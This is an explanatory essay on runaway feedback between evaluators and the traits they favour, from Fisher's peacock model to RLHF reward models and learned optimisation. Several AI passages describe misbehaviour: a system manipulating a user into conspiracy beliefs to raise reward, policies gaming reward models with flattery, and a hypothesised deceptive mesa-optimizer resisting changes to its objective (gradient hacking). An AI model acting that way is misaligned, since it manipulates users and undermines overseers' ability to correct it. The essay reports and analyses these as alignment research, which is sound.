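# Runaway feedback between evaluators and the traits they score, from mate choice to machine learning

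## When the judge and the judged change together

In runaway feedback, an evaluator's preference and the trait it favours reinforce each other, so that both end up far from where they started. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, proposed such a process in the early twentieth century to explain ornaments like the peacock's tail. Machine learning researchers now ask whether something similar happens in systems that learn from choices and scores, because the evaluator there may also change in response to what it has scored.

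Someone might write business letters with an AI assistant that offers two drafts of each letter, and send the one she likes better. At first she slightly prefers the more polished draft, with its balanced clauses and warm closing line. The company that runs the assistant trains the next version on choices like hers, so all its drafts are more polished. After some months of reading them, she finds plain prose curt. She now prefers polish more strongly than she did at first, and the company trains on those choices as well. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, yet after enough rounds the drafts may be worse than the original ones at getting a supplier to answer, which was her purpose in writing.

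Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse this situation mathematically. They point out that earlier work on models retrained on users' picks mostly held the users' preferences fixed, although seeing a model's output affects what people come to like. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), text from language models is affecting the criteria that the AI field applies to its scientific papers. This may be one half of a feedback loop. The other half would be training a model on the altered judgments, and the finding doesn't show whether anyone does that.

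The letter-writer is an evaluator, meaning something that scores or chooses among candidates. A peahen, a paid rater or a piece of software can also be an evaluator. Her criterion is what she favours at a given time, and the trait is the property of the drafts that this criterion scores, here their polish. Her goal in picking drafts is to get replies. Her liking for a draft is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal.

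Coupling is the strength with which a change in the trait moves the criterion, or the reverse. For the direction from trait to criterion, Wei and colleagues use a single number, $\beta$. They represent users' taste in round $t$ as a vector $w_t$ and the average features of the retrained model's output as $\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$, and they let taste move part of the way towards output:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

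When $\beta$ is 0.1, each round's taste is nine tenths the previous taste and one tenth what the model now produces. If $\beta$ were zero, taste would never change. In their mathematical model, how strongly the criterion affects the trait depends on how sharply users choose, how many candidates they choose from, and how much of the training data consists of their choices.

Runaway happens when the trait and the criterion reinforce each other's movement, so that a small change grows. An anchor is a pull on either one from outside this loop. Suppliers who throw away florid letters unread would be an anchor if their failure to reply got back to the letter-writer. Letters written before the assistant existed, which the company mixes into every training run, would be another.

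### How people's choices train a language model

Several of the machine-learning cases build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. They then show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. The probability that answer A beats answer B is usually modelled as $e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$, where $r$ is the score, so if A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. It maximises $r - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the second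 term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty, though RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text.

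RLHF therefore has two evaluators, the people who compare answers and the reward model that stands in for them. Either can stay fixed while the policy exploits it, be corrected towards an outside goal, or shift in response to the policy's own output. Writers on AI often discuss these three situations together, and all three can end with a system pursuing a proxy, but they work differently and need different remedies.

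### A fixed evaluator that the policy exploits

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that picks up on length as a sign of quality because informative answers tend to be long. Training against it then yields longer answers that are no better. The reward model does not change during training, but the policy moves into a region where higher scores no longer go with higher quality. This is overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy score after true quality has stopped rising or has begun to fall. Lambert separates it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can do well on new examples too, as long as the same reward model scores them.

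The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

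Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the law a more exact form. They picture a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can only observe a metric $M$, and who keeps just those states of the world where $M$ is above some threshold. The link between $M$ and $G$ can then fail in several ways:

- If $M$ is $G$ plus random noise, the states that pass a high threshold are partly good and partly lucky, so $G$ comes out lower than $M$ suggests. No inexact metric escapes this.
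- Selection can push into extremes where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge, for instance, may read low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- The regulator's own action can break the link. Someone who sites windmills using a map of wind speeds may find that the windmills have slowed the wind.
- Other people may respond to the metric for their own ends, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

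The windmill example comes closest to a loop, since the regulator's choices alter what the gauge measures. But the gauge still measures wind in the same way, because $M$ is a given function that stays fixed, and only the world the regulator applies it to changes.

A fixed evaluator can still do serious harm, so plain exploitation is not necessarily milder than runaway. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, $M = G + \xi$, to examine how the strength of Goodhart's law depends on the error $\xi$. When the error follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. When the error has a power-law tail that is thicker than the goal's tail, so that huge errors are more common than hugely good candidates, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ turns negative among the top scorers, and pushing harder on the metric makes things worse.

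The RLHF penalty helps imperfectly here. It limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, whatever the direction. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a policy can take on a flattering tone while barely changing its overall divergence from that model.

### An evaluator that someone corrects

The obvious response to long, empty answers is to show them to people, collect new comparisons, and retrain the reward model so that it stops rewarding length. The criterion now changes in response to the policy, as in the letter-writer's loop, but here the new comparisons set the direction of the change. They bring in information from outside the loop, and if the people making them still want what they wanted before, each correction pulls the reward model back towards the same goal.

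*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a clean version of this arrangement. One large "gold" reward model stands in for the human labellers and supplies the labels used to train much smaller proxy reward models. This gives the proxies a definite standard, so one can measure how close they get to it. Correction may still lag behind the policy, which can find a new gap each time someone closes an old one. That is frustrating for the developer, but the evaluator's errors do not cause further errors in the same direction.

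How long this holds depends on where the evaluator's corrections come from. Wang and colleagues group many kinds of mutual adjustment under the name evaluator–policy co-adaptation, and warn that an evaluator and policy that adapt to each other without external grounding can settle on shared shortcuts. If the developer gradually replaces human comparisons with comparisons by an earlier copy of the policy, at some point the evaluator will stop tracking the goal and start tracking the policy, even though the retraining schedule looks the same from month to month.

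### An evaluator that its own selections move

The letter-writer's taste and the drafts shape each other, and nothing outside that loop decides which way her taste goes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes such evaluators formally. The standard model of reinforcement learning has one reward function, which scores each step the system takes. The paper replaces it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" a person might be in, and lets the system's actions change that state along with the rest of the environment.

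In their simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would now score being shown them at −100, but once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores the same action at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his scores as he gives them will accept the initial loss and convert him, provided it looks more than two steps ahead. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether one uses his original scores or his later ones, since no single course of action is best by both. Goodhart's law assumes that the goal stays fixed while the proxy diverges from it. When the evaluator changes, there may be no agreed goal against which to measure the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a purely formal solution exists.

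Bob's system has an incentive to change him. Exposure alone would shift the letter-writer's taste, even if her assistant had no such incentive. Removing the incentive to influence people would therefore help Bob but might not help her.

Bob's case also shows that a change in the evaluator need not lead to runaway. He changes state once, the system keeps showing him the same material, and he doesn't change again. Runaway requires feedback in which each change produces another.

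### Positive and negative feedback

Feedback is negative when the effects of a change oppose it. For example, a thermostat switches the heating off when the room gets warm, and a person corrects a reward model after noticing padded answers. Feedback is positive when the effects of a change reinforce it, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker.

Positive feedback is necessary for runaway but does not guarantee it. Suppose the drafts become one unit more polished by accident, readers' taste follows, and training on their choices adds another half unit. The next rounds add a quarter unit, then an eighth, and the total levels off near two units, twice the original change. If each round instead adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, the additions are 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, and the polish keeps increasing until an outside pressure is strong enough to stop it.

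An anchor can turn the second situation into the first. In this toy arithmetic, if 40% of every training set consists of old letters that nobody selected according to current taste, only 60% of the response gets through, and the multiplier falls from 1.2 to 0.72. After a one-unit accident, the loop no longer runs away, but it still settles about 3.6 units from where it began.

High scores alongside poor results can come from either a fixed evaluator or one that has changed. One way to tell is to have the current evaluator rescore output from the start of the process. A fixed evaluator will give it the same score as before. If the score has changed, comparing the old and new scores with something outside the loop, such as whether the suppliers answered, can help explain why. If the new score agrees better with that outside measure, this suggests the evaluator has been corrected. If it agrees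 worse and the evaluator now favours recent output, this suggests the output has changed the evaluator. The check is rougher with people, because their judgments vary from day to day and they may remember their earlier answers.

### The eight cases

The eight cases below differ mainly in what the evaluator is and how it changes. The first is the oldest, Fisher's account of the peacock's tail, in which heredity links preference to ornament. Some writers on AI have used sexual selection to explain how a trained system might come to pursue proxy goals of its own. That analogy is discussed separately because it could fail even if Fisher was right about birds.

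Reinforcement learning may produce runaway feedback without any human involvement. Many algorithms train a policy on a network's estimates of future reward, while the network learns from what the policy does. In recommender systems, users' clicks shape the recommendations, which may in turn shape users' tastes. With generative models, the outputs users choose can also become training data for the next model, a step that Wei and colleagues formalise.

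When language models judge their own training data, there is again no human evaluator, and the evaluator and policy are the same network, or nearly so. The list includes reward models and rubrics (written scoring guides) that developers update as the policy changes, largely for contrast, because many of them may prove to be corrected evaluators. The remaining case is people whose standards shift as they rate AI assistants. This case matters for the others because fresh human judgments are often proposed as a way to anchor a loop, and they can do that only if the assistants have not already shifted the standards of the people who give them.

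## Peacock tails and the preference for them

A peacock's tail takes energy to grow, makes the bird less agile and may make it easier for predators to see. Charles Darwin argued that such tails evolved because peahens chose mates that had them, and he credited birds with an aesthetic sense. His explanation left open why peahens have this taste and why it is so extreme. Fisher proposed, in a 1915 article and in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), that the taste itself evolves, just as the tail does.

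The peahen is the evaluator, and her criterion is how strongly she prefers long tails. The criterion changes from one generation to the next because each generation has different peahens, who inherit their preferences, so no individual peahen has to change her mind as the letter-writer does.

### Fisher's argument

In Fisher's account, slightly longer tails at first came with an ordinary advantage, such as slightly better health. Peahens that favoured longer-tailed males therefore had healthier chicks, and the preference spread along with the tails.

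Once the preference is common, a long tail brings a male extra mates regardless of its effect on his health. A peahen that picks a long-tailed male tends to have long-tailed sons, which will also attract mates, and her daughters tend to inherit her preference. Genes for long tails and genes for preferring them therefore collect in the same families. When peahens choose long-tailed males, they also spread the preference, because those males carry genes for it that they don't express. The stronger preference then selects for still longer tails.

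Fisher expected the peacock's tail and the female preference for it to advance "with ever increasing speed", because their rate of change would be proportional to how far they had already developed. He also expected the process to stop, either when a longer tail reduced a male's survival enough to offset the extra matings it brought him, or when so few ornamented males survived that females no longer benefited from preferring them.

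UC Santa Cruz's *Runaway Sexual Selection* illustrates the first part of the loop with a small numerical example, using an organism with one copy of each gene. Half the females mate only with ornamented males, and the rest have no preference. If half the males are ornamented, they get three quarters of the matings, which gives them a fitness of 3/2, compared with 1/2 for plain males.

The link between the two genes develops as the same population breeds. Suppose the genes start out independent, and each offspring gets each gene from either parent at random. After one round of mating, 55% of the ornamented offspring carry the gene for choosiness, compared with about 42% of the plain ones. In the next round, the choosy females again pick ornamented males, and the choosiness gene rises from 50% to 51.25% of the population. Choosy females have no more offspring than the others, so their gene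 spreads only because it is more common in the ornamented males, which get more matings.

### From argument to equations

Fisher gave no formal genetic model, and for half a century nobody could confirm that the runaway was possible. Lande (1981) showed that it was, for species in which males contribute nothing but genes and females have many males to choose from. His model covers traits that many genes influence, such as tail length. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, review some twenty later models built on the same framework and give its two basic equations:

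$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G\,s \qquad\qquad \Delta y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,B\,s$$

Here $z$ is the average ornament among males and $y$ is the average preference among females. The selection gradient $s$ is the net selection on the ornament, which increases males' mating success but reduces their survival. $G$ is the genetic variance of the ornament, or how much it varies among males for inherited reasons. $B$ is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, which is positive when genes that lengthen males' tails tend to occur together with genes that make females prefer long tails. The factors of one half appear because only males express the ornament, so selection acts on only half of the parents.

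The second equation has no term for direct selection on female preference, because in this model every female mates and her preference affects neither her survival nor the number of her young. The preference changes only as an indirect result of selection on males, at a rate that $B$ sets. $B$ is therefore the coupling from trait to criterion. The coupling in the other direction is in $s$, which rises when females prefer longer ornaments.

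The population stops evolving when $s$ is zero, where the matings gained exactly balance the survival lost. Many combinations of tail length and preference meet this condition, since a stronger preference can offset the lower survival that comes with a longer tail. On a graph, these combinations form a line of equilibria. Natural selection limits tail length, but nothing outside the feedback loop holds the preference at a particular value, so the population can stop anywhere along the line.

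Lande and Arnold (1985) point out that chance can then carry a population along the line without selection favouring the move. In computer simulations by Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues, this drift could quickly produce groups that no longer mated with each other. Mead and Arnold report that other theorists think drift is too inefficient to explain many new species.

Dividing one equation by the other shows that a population always moves along a path of slope $B/G$. If this path is flatter than the line of equilibria, natural selection comes to balance the preference and the population returns to the line, though usually at a new point. If the path is steeper, the preference grows faster than natural selection can offset, and the result is a runaway in which each step away from the line makes the next one larger. The threshold value of $B/G$ depends on how strongly natural selection acts on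 the ornament and on the form and strength of the preference.

Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model instead uses one gene for the ornament and one for the preference. Xu, Lerch and Servedio (2023) describe and extend it in *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength*. The first gene gives males an ornament that reduces their survival by a fraction $k$. The second makes a female $1+\alpha$ times as likely to choose an ornamented male as a plain one when she meets one of each. If a fraction $p$ of females have this preference, a rare ornament spreads when $p\alpha$ exceeds roughly $k/(1-k)$. For example, if the ornament kills a fifth of the males that have it and half the females prefer it, it spreads only if those females are more than one and a half times as likely to choose an ornamented male as a plain one.

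In this model the link between the genes follows from the mating itself, and nobody has to assume a value for it. With weak selection, the association is about

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,p(1-p)\,t(1-t)$$

where $t$ is the frequency of the ornament gene and $D$ measures how much more often the two genes occur together than chance would predict. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and both genes at 50%, $D$ is 0.00625, so 25.6% of individuals carry both genes instead of 25%. The coupling is real but slight. It also disappears as the ornament becomes universal, because females then have nothing to choose between.

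According to Mead and Arnold, models with one gene for the trait and one for the preference cannot produce a runaway trait. This is because a gene cannot spread beyond the whole population, whereas a tail can always get longer. Kirkpatrick's model does have a line of equilibria, like Lande's, but *Geography, assortative mating, and the effects of sexual selection on speciation* notes that the two lines arise for different reasons.

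### A worked example

Let the ornament that is best for survival be 0, let $G$ be 1, and let the selection gradient be

$$s = y - \frac{z}{10}$$

Female preference, $y$, pushes the ornament, $z$, up by the strength of the preference, and natural selection pushes it back by a tenth of its distance from the optimum, leaving a net push of $s$. Each generation, $z$ changes by $s/2$ and $y$ by $Bs/2$. The population starts with no ornament and a slight preference that arose by chance, so $z = 0$, $y = 0.1$ and $s = 0.1$.

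The change in the gradient from one generation to the next is

$$\Delta s = \Delta y - \frac{\Delta z}{10} = \frac{(B - 0.1)}{2}\,s$$

The outcome therefore depends on whether $B$ is above or below 0.1. With $B = 0.05$, the gradient shrinks by 2.5% a generation. The gradients over all generations sum to $0.1/0.025 = 4$, so the ornament rises by 2 in total and the preference by 0.1. The system settles at $z = 2$ and $y = 0.2$, where the gradient is $0.2 - 2/10 = 0$. With $B = 0.2$, the gradient grows by 5% a generation and doubles about every 14 generations.

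| Generation | Ornament, $B=0.05$ | Preference, $B=0.05$ | Ornament, $B=0.2$ | Preference, $B=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 1.44 | 0.17 | 10.5 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 0.19 | 130.5 | 26.2 |
| Eventually | 2 | 0.20 | no limit | no limit |

For the first ten generations, the two populations look so alike that someone who measured only their ornaments would have trouble telling which one was running away.

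Coupling below the threshold still enlarges the ornament. If $B$ were zero, the preference would stay at 0.1 and the ornament would settle at 1, so a coupling of 0.05 doubles the final ornament without a runaway. In general the ornament settles at $0.1/(0.1-B)$, which gives 10 when $B$ is 0.09. An extreme ornament is therefore poor evidence of a runaway, since a stable process close to the threshold could also have produced it.

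The example takes $B$ as given and assumes females always prefer a longer ornament, which biologists call an open-ended preference. With an absolute preference, each female instead has a favourite length and likes males less the further they are from it. This makes runaway much harder. In the version that Xu and colleagues analyse, the line of equilibria always has a slope greater than 1, and the covariance that mating generates gives $B/G \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\nu H$. Here $H$ is the genetic variance in females' favourite lengths, and $\nu$ is larger when each female tolerates less deviation from her favourite. By this formula, runaway requires $\nu H$ to be above 2, so females would have to be very fussy and also differ greatly in their favourite lengths. Since the formula holds only for weak preferences, Xu and colleagues conclude that under weak selection the line is always stable as long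 as fussiness itself doesn't evolve.

Two other papers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway sexual selection when female preferences are directly selected*, found that open-ended preferences are particularly prone to runaway, and that absolute preferences lead to it only when there are very large differences between females. The simulations in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* let the genetic quantities evolve for up to 10,000 generations, but these quantities never met Lande's condition for a runaway when preferences were absolute. So Fisher's process seems to need evaluators who always prefer more of the trait.

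### When choosing has a cost

In Lande's model, females lose nothing by being choosy. A real choosy female may spend time searching, meet a predator on the way or fail to find a mate at all. Because of these disadvantages, selection acts directly on the preference and restrains it independently of any selection on the trait.

In the worked example, suppose the preference also loses a fraction $c$ of its value every generation. The only equilibrium is now where $s$ and $y$ are both zero, with no preference and no ornament. With $B = 0.05$, even a very small loss eventually brings the population back there, because nothing maintains the preference once the gradient has faded. With $B = 0.2$, a loss of 10% a generation is enough to stop the runaway. More generally, Mead and Arnold report that direct selection on the preference can reduce the line of equilibria to a single point, which sometimes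 has no exaggerated ornament. Results like this made many biologists lose interest in Fisher's process for a time.

Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee got around the problem in 1991 by adding biased mutation. Random changes to the genes behind an elaborate ornament are more likely to spoil it than to improve it. Female choice must keep restoring what mutation removes, so the gradient never falls to zero and the preference keeps getting a boost that can offset the fitness it loses. In the worked example, with $B = 0.05$ and $c = 0.01$, if mutation reduces the ornament by 0.05 each generation, the population settles at $z = 1.5$ and $y = 0.25$. The preference persists even though it lowers fitness, but in a stable balance rather than a runaway.

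Hall and colleagues found that direct selection on the preference makes a runaway less likely, but that one can still occur if females with stronger preferences end up with sufficiently more ornamented mates. This is consistent with the example. With $B = 0.2$ and a cost of only 1%, the ornament climbs to about 500 units over some 270 generations, then reverses, passes zero and swings even further the other way. No real animal's ornament could become that extreme.

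### Cycles and wandering

The ornament starts to shrink because the preference for it weakens first. While the ornament is growing fast, its success in mating raises the preference faster than the cost of the preference lowers it. As natural selection against the ornament strengthens and growth slows, that cost begins to outweigh the gain. The preference falls, and the ornament then loses the mating advantage that made it worth having.

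In 1995 Iwasa and Pomiankowski described a model in which such swings stay within bounds and repeat forever. Mead and Arnold explain that the result depends on the shape of natural selection. In the usual models, survival falls as soon as the ornament moves away from its optimum. Iwasa and Pomiankowski instead used a plateau, so that modest ornaments barely reduce survival but large ones reduce it sharply. A small ornament can then start growing easily, but the sharp drop in survival eventually stops it. Later models produced cycles with more ordinary forms of selection too. Mead and Arnold suggest that such perpetual change might account for the variety of ornaments in newts, jumping spiders and some birds. They propose following populations over time to see whether their ornaments rise and fall, though this would be slow.

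Miller and Todd (1993), in *Evolutionary wanderlust*, simulated populations that evolved along no fixed path. Each of 100 individuals had two traits, which determined its position on a map. Its genes also encoded a directional preference, an arrow from a parent's position towards an ideal mate some distance away. A candidate's chance of acceptance fell with distance from that ideal, and an individual that no one accepted left no offspring. Arrows pointing to an empty part of the map therefore tended to die out, while traits evolved towards where most arrows pointed.

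The population started in the middle of the map with every arrow pointing north-east. With no natural selection, it moved north-east for many generations. From about generation 200, chance changes gradually turned the arrows north and then west, and the population turned with them. The direction was consistent over short periods, because traits and preferences reinforced each other, but unpredictable over long ones.

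Miller and Todd then added natural selection, with the best position for survival in the south-west corner. The population first moved north-east for about a dozen generations, against natural selection. It then turned, reached the best position within about 200 generations and stayed for a while, with its arrows now also pointing at the corner. By generation 378 the arrows pointed in all directions. Around generation 400 most of them pointed north, and by generation 450 the population had clearly left the corner. When the arrows pointed south-west from the start, the population reached the corner within 50 generations but still left later.

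This result is striking because the evaluators' criterion stopped matching what was good for survival even though the environment hadn't changed. But it partly reflects how Miller and Todd built the simulation. They set a minimum length for the arrows, so no individual could evolve to be content with a mate like its parents, and they imposed no direct penalty for having a preference. They also used a small population, in which chance has a strong effect. The preference kept moving at a fairly steady rate, which is a weaker result than Fisher's acceleration.

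Chance can also overwhelm the feedback. Xu and colleagues simulated competition between a gene for a stronger preference and a gene for a weaker one, starting with equal numbers of each. In theory, the stronger preference should always win. In populations of 1,000, with mutation removing the male ornament at a rate of one in a thousand, it won 52% of the runs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. It won 99% when they raised the mutation rate to one in ten, which keeps many plain males in the population for females to reject but is unrealistically high.

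### Ornaments as honest signals

According to the good-genes theory, a well-known rival to Fisher's account, ornaments remain reliable signs of a male's quality. Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that a burdensome ornament can show quality because a weak male could not sustain it. On this view, the preference for long tails persists because peahens that choose long-tailed males have healthier offspring of both sexes.

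The two explanations differ in what constrains the female preference. Under the good-genes hypothesis, selection favours healthier males whether or not females care about ornaments, so the preference can track health, which lies outside the feedback loop. In Fisher's process, once a long tail has lost its initial advantage, it benefits a son only because females like it.

Mead and Arnold object to how textbooks present Fisher's runaway process and good genes as alternatives. Even if ornaments signal quality and females choose by them, mating still brings together genes for the ornament and genes for the preference, so Fisher's process operates as well. They find that runaway is possible in every family of models they review, including those with good genes. How much each process contributes is still an open question.

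Mark Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton argued in 1997 that the contribution of good genes is probably small. The benefit depends on the association between preference and ornament and on the association between ornament and overall fitness, so weakness in either reduces it. Their estimate multiplies the genetic correlation between preference and fitness by the square root of the preference's heritability and the standard deviation of inherited fitness. If the correlation is 0.1, the heritability is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the preference shifts by only 1% of its standard deviation in a generation ($0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2$). Even a small direct loss of fitness from choosing could outweigh that. *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference* disputes the conclusion that indirect selection is likely to be the weaker force. The argument that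 indirect benefits are small also threatens Fisher's process, because there the preference also gains only through its association with something else.

### What experiments on animals have found

Mead and Arnold consider it conclusively established that female choice drives the evolution of many ornaments. Fisher's process also requires a genetic correlation between ornament and preference, and a runaway requires that correlation to exceed a threshold.

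The best-known positive result comes from Wilkinson and Reillo (1994), in *Female choice response to artificial selection on an exaggerated male trait*. They studied a fly whose eyes sit at the ends of stalks, which are much longer in males. In the wild, males with wide-set eyes for their size roosted with more females in the evening. In the laboratory, they bred flies for 13 generations, selecting males with long eye spans in some lines and short eye spans in others, and then let the females choose mates. Females from the long lines and from an unselected population preferred males with long eye spans, while females from the short lines preferred males with short ones.

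The breeding programme targeted the males' eyes, yet the females' taste reversed, as one would expect if the same families carry genes for both. This is good evidence that selecting on the trait also changes the criterion in this species. But the experimenters chose which males bred, using the same rule throughout, so the females' changed taste could not affect later generations of males. The experiment therefore tested only half the loop. Wilkinson and Reillo also found no sign in the field that choosing harmed females' survival or fertility, which is close to Lande's assumption that choosing does no such harm.

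The same flies also support the good-genes view. Some males carry a selfish X chromosome that is passed on more often than usual, so they father too many daughters. Wilkinson and colleagues (1998), in *Male eye span in stalk-eyed flies indicates genetic quality*, argue that a long eye span indicates genes that suppress this effect, and report that 22 generations of artificial selection changed the sex ratio of the offspring. A female that picks a male with a long eye span may get useful information about his genes, while her choice also builds the correlation that Fisher described.

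Results from other species are much weaker. *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection* (Greenfield and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of published estimates, found significant positive correlations in fewer than 20% of the species studied, and an overall correlation only slightly above zero. No thorough study that covered several subgroups found a significant positive correlation. Greenfield and colleagues suggest that females who judge several traits at once may weaken the correlation with any single trait, and that the correlation may come and go, with Fisher's process working only some of the time.

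*Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection* (Sharma, Wilson and Hosken, 2016) replies that most of the experiments were too small to find the correlation even if it was there. A rough calculation supports this. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 requires about 780 independent pairs of measurements, and more if each measurement is noisy, as estimates of genetic values are. Yet a correlation of 0.1 may be enough for a runaway. In the worked example the threshold for $B$ was 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1 if ornament and preference have the same genetic variance. Weak natural selection on an ornament would lower the threshold further. A small average correlation is therefore evidence that strong coupling is not common, but it cannot rule out runaways in particular species.

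Studies of fruit flies disagree about how male attractiveness and female preference are genetically correlated. In *Drosophila melanogaster*, *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences* found that genotypes with attractive males also had choosy females, as theory predicts. *Hemiclonal analysis of interacting phenotypes in male and female Drosophila melanogaster* found the reverse, with a correlation of −0.836 across 12 genotypes. With so few genotypes, only a correlation stronger than about 0.58 in either direction would be significant, so a study of this size can detect only large effects. Both studies measured how choosy females were, which isn't quite the same as how much they liked a particular ornament. In a related species, *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons* examined waxy chemicals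 on the males' bodies and found that their correlations with female preference were all positive, but none was significant.

*The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix* (Roff, 2025) came closer to reproducing the whole feedback loop. In some lines of crickets, females mated with males they preferred, and in others with males picked at random. Time spent calling was one of the traits females cared about most, and their choices put it under strong direct selection that should have increased it. It did not change over the experiment, although volume, chirp rate and other parts of the song did. In the multi-trait version of the basic equations, selection on one trait can hold back or shift another, so this result need not refute the theory. But it does show that knowing which trait an evaluator favours may not be enough to predict which trait will change.

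None of these experiments recorded an ornament and a preference accelerating together, as Fisher predicted. Finding a correlation between the two would not establish this either, because that also requires knowing how strongly natural selection resists the ornament and how much choosing reduces the female's fitness. Mead and Arnold reviewed the field in 2004 and found no measurements of direct selection on preferences. They thought stable outcomes might be the most common in nature, since these need less extreme genetic values. Some writers have since used the peacock to argue about AI training, but it illustrates Fisher's theory without confirming it, and its tail could equally have come from a feedback loop that reached a stable point.

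## Whether sexual selection explains proxy goals in trained systems

A network trained on one objective may end up pursuing another. Some writers on AI see a precedent in the peacock, because peahens came to prefer males with tails that make survival harder. If the comparison holds, Fisher's theory might help predict when training will produce a proxy goal and how strongly the system will pursue it. But something in the training process would have to select as the peahen does, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

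### Searches that produce other searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this debate. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Training is a search through possible settings of a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. It usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. If the trained network is also an optimizer, for example one that compares plans before it acts, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is called a mesa-objective.

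No one writes a trained system's mesa-objective, the goal it learns to pursue. Training keeps whatever works on the training examples. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and in the training mazes every door is red and nothing else is. An agent that seeks red things will earn as much reward as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

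In *Gradient hacking* (2019), Hubinger describes a more worrying possibility, in which a deceptive mesa-optimizer deliberately steers how gradient descent changes it. For instance, it might check whether its objective has changed and perform terribly if it has. Any small change to the objective would then increase the loss, so gradient descent would leave the objective as it is. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long online discussion among people who tried to build an example by hand but found neither a good example nor a proof that one is impossible. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) reports similar failures, though it acknowledges that a lack of ingenuity may have been the cause.

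John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) describes a process that needs no scheming agent. He pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling down a bumpy surface. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small bump can keep it from reaching a steep drop nearby. When two bumps push it in different directions, it follows one of them, and over a long run it tends to travel beside the bumps that steer it most effectively. Eventually it rolls along a nearly flat path between high walls.

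Wentworth calls such self-reinforcing patterns demons. One of his examples is a gene that biases inheritance in its own favour, as the selfish X chromosome in stalk-eyed flies does. Another is managers who change how their company evaluates them, so that looking good has less and less to do with profit. He distinguishes a demon from an ordinary pit in the surface, where the ball stops without any selection among alternatives. He couldn't say what conditions produce demons.

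### Kidd's comparison

In *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, Ryan Kidd (2022) concludes that Fisherian runaway is not gradient hacking. He still finds the peacock instructive because it suggests that a search process can come to favour a harmful proxy without any agent intending it.

Kidd first argues that mate choice gives quicker and more reliable feedback than natural selection. Natural selection works on random changes, and the death of a badly built bird is a sparse signal that may come only after it has grown its tail, whereas a peahen can see the tail straight away. "Quicker" is doubtful, since mating and predation both change gene frequencies once a generation. But selection through mate choice can be very strong. In the earlier example with half the females choosy, ornamented males got three times as many matings as plain ones. To produce the same difference, predators would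 have to kill two thirds of the plain males before they bred and none of the ornamented ones.

Kidd's second premise is that mate choice settles on a visible proxy. Females may prefer a large tail because it shows that a male is agile and good at finding food, or the preference may have arisen by chance. Either way, Fisher's loop then reinforces the preference.

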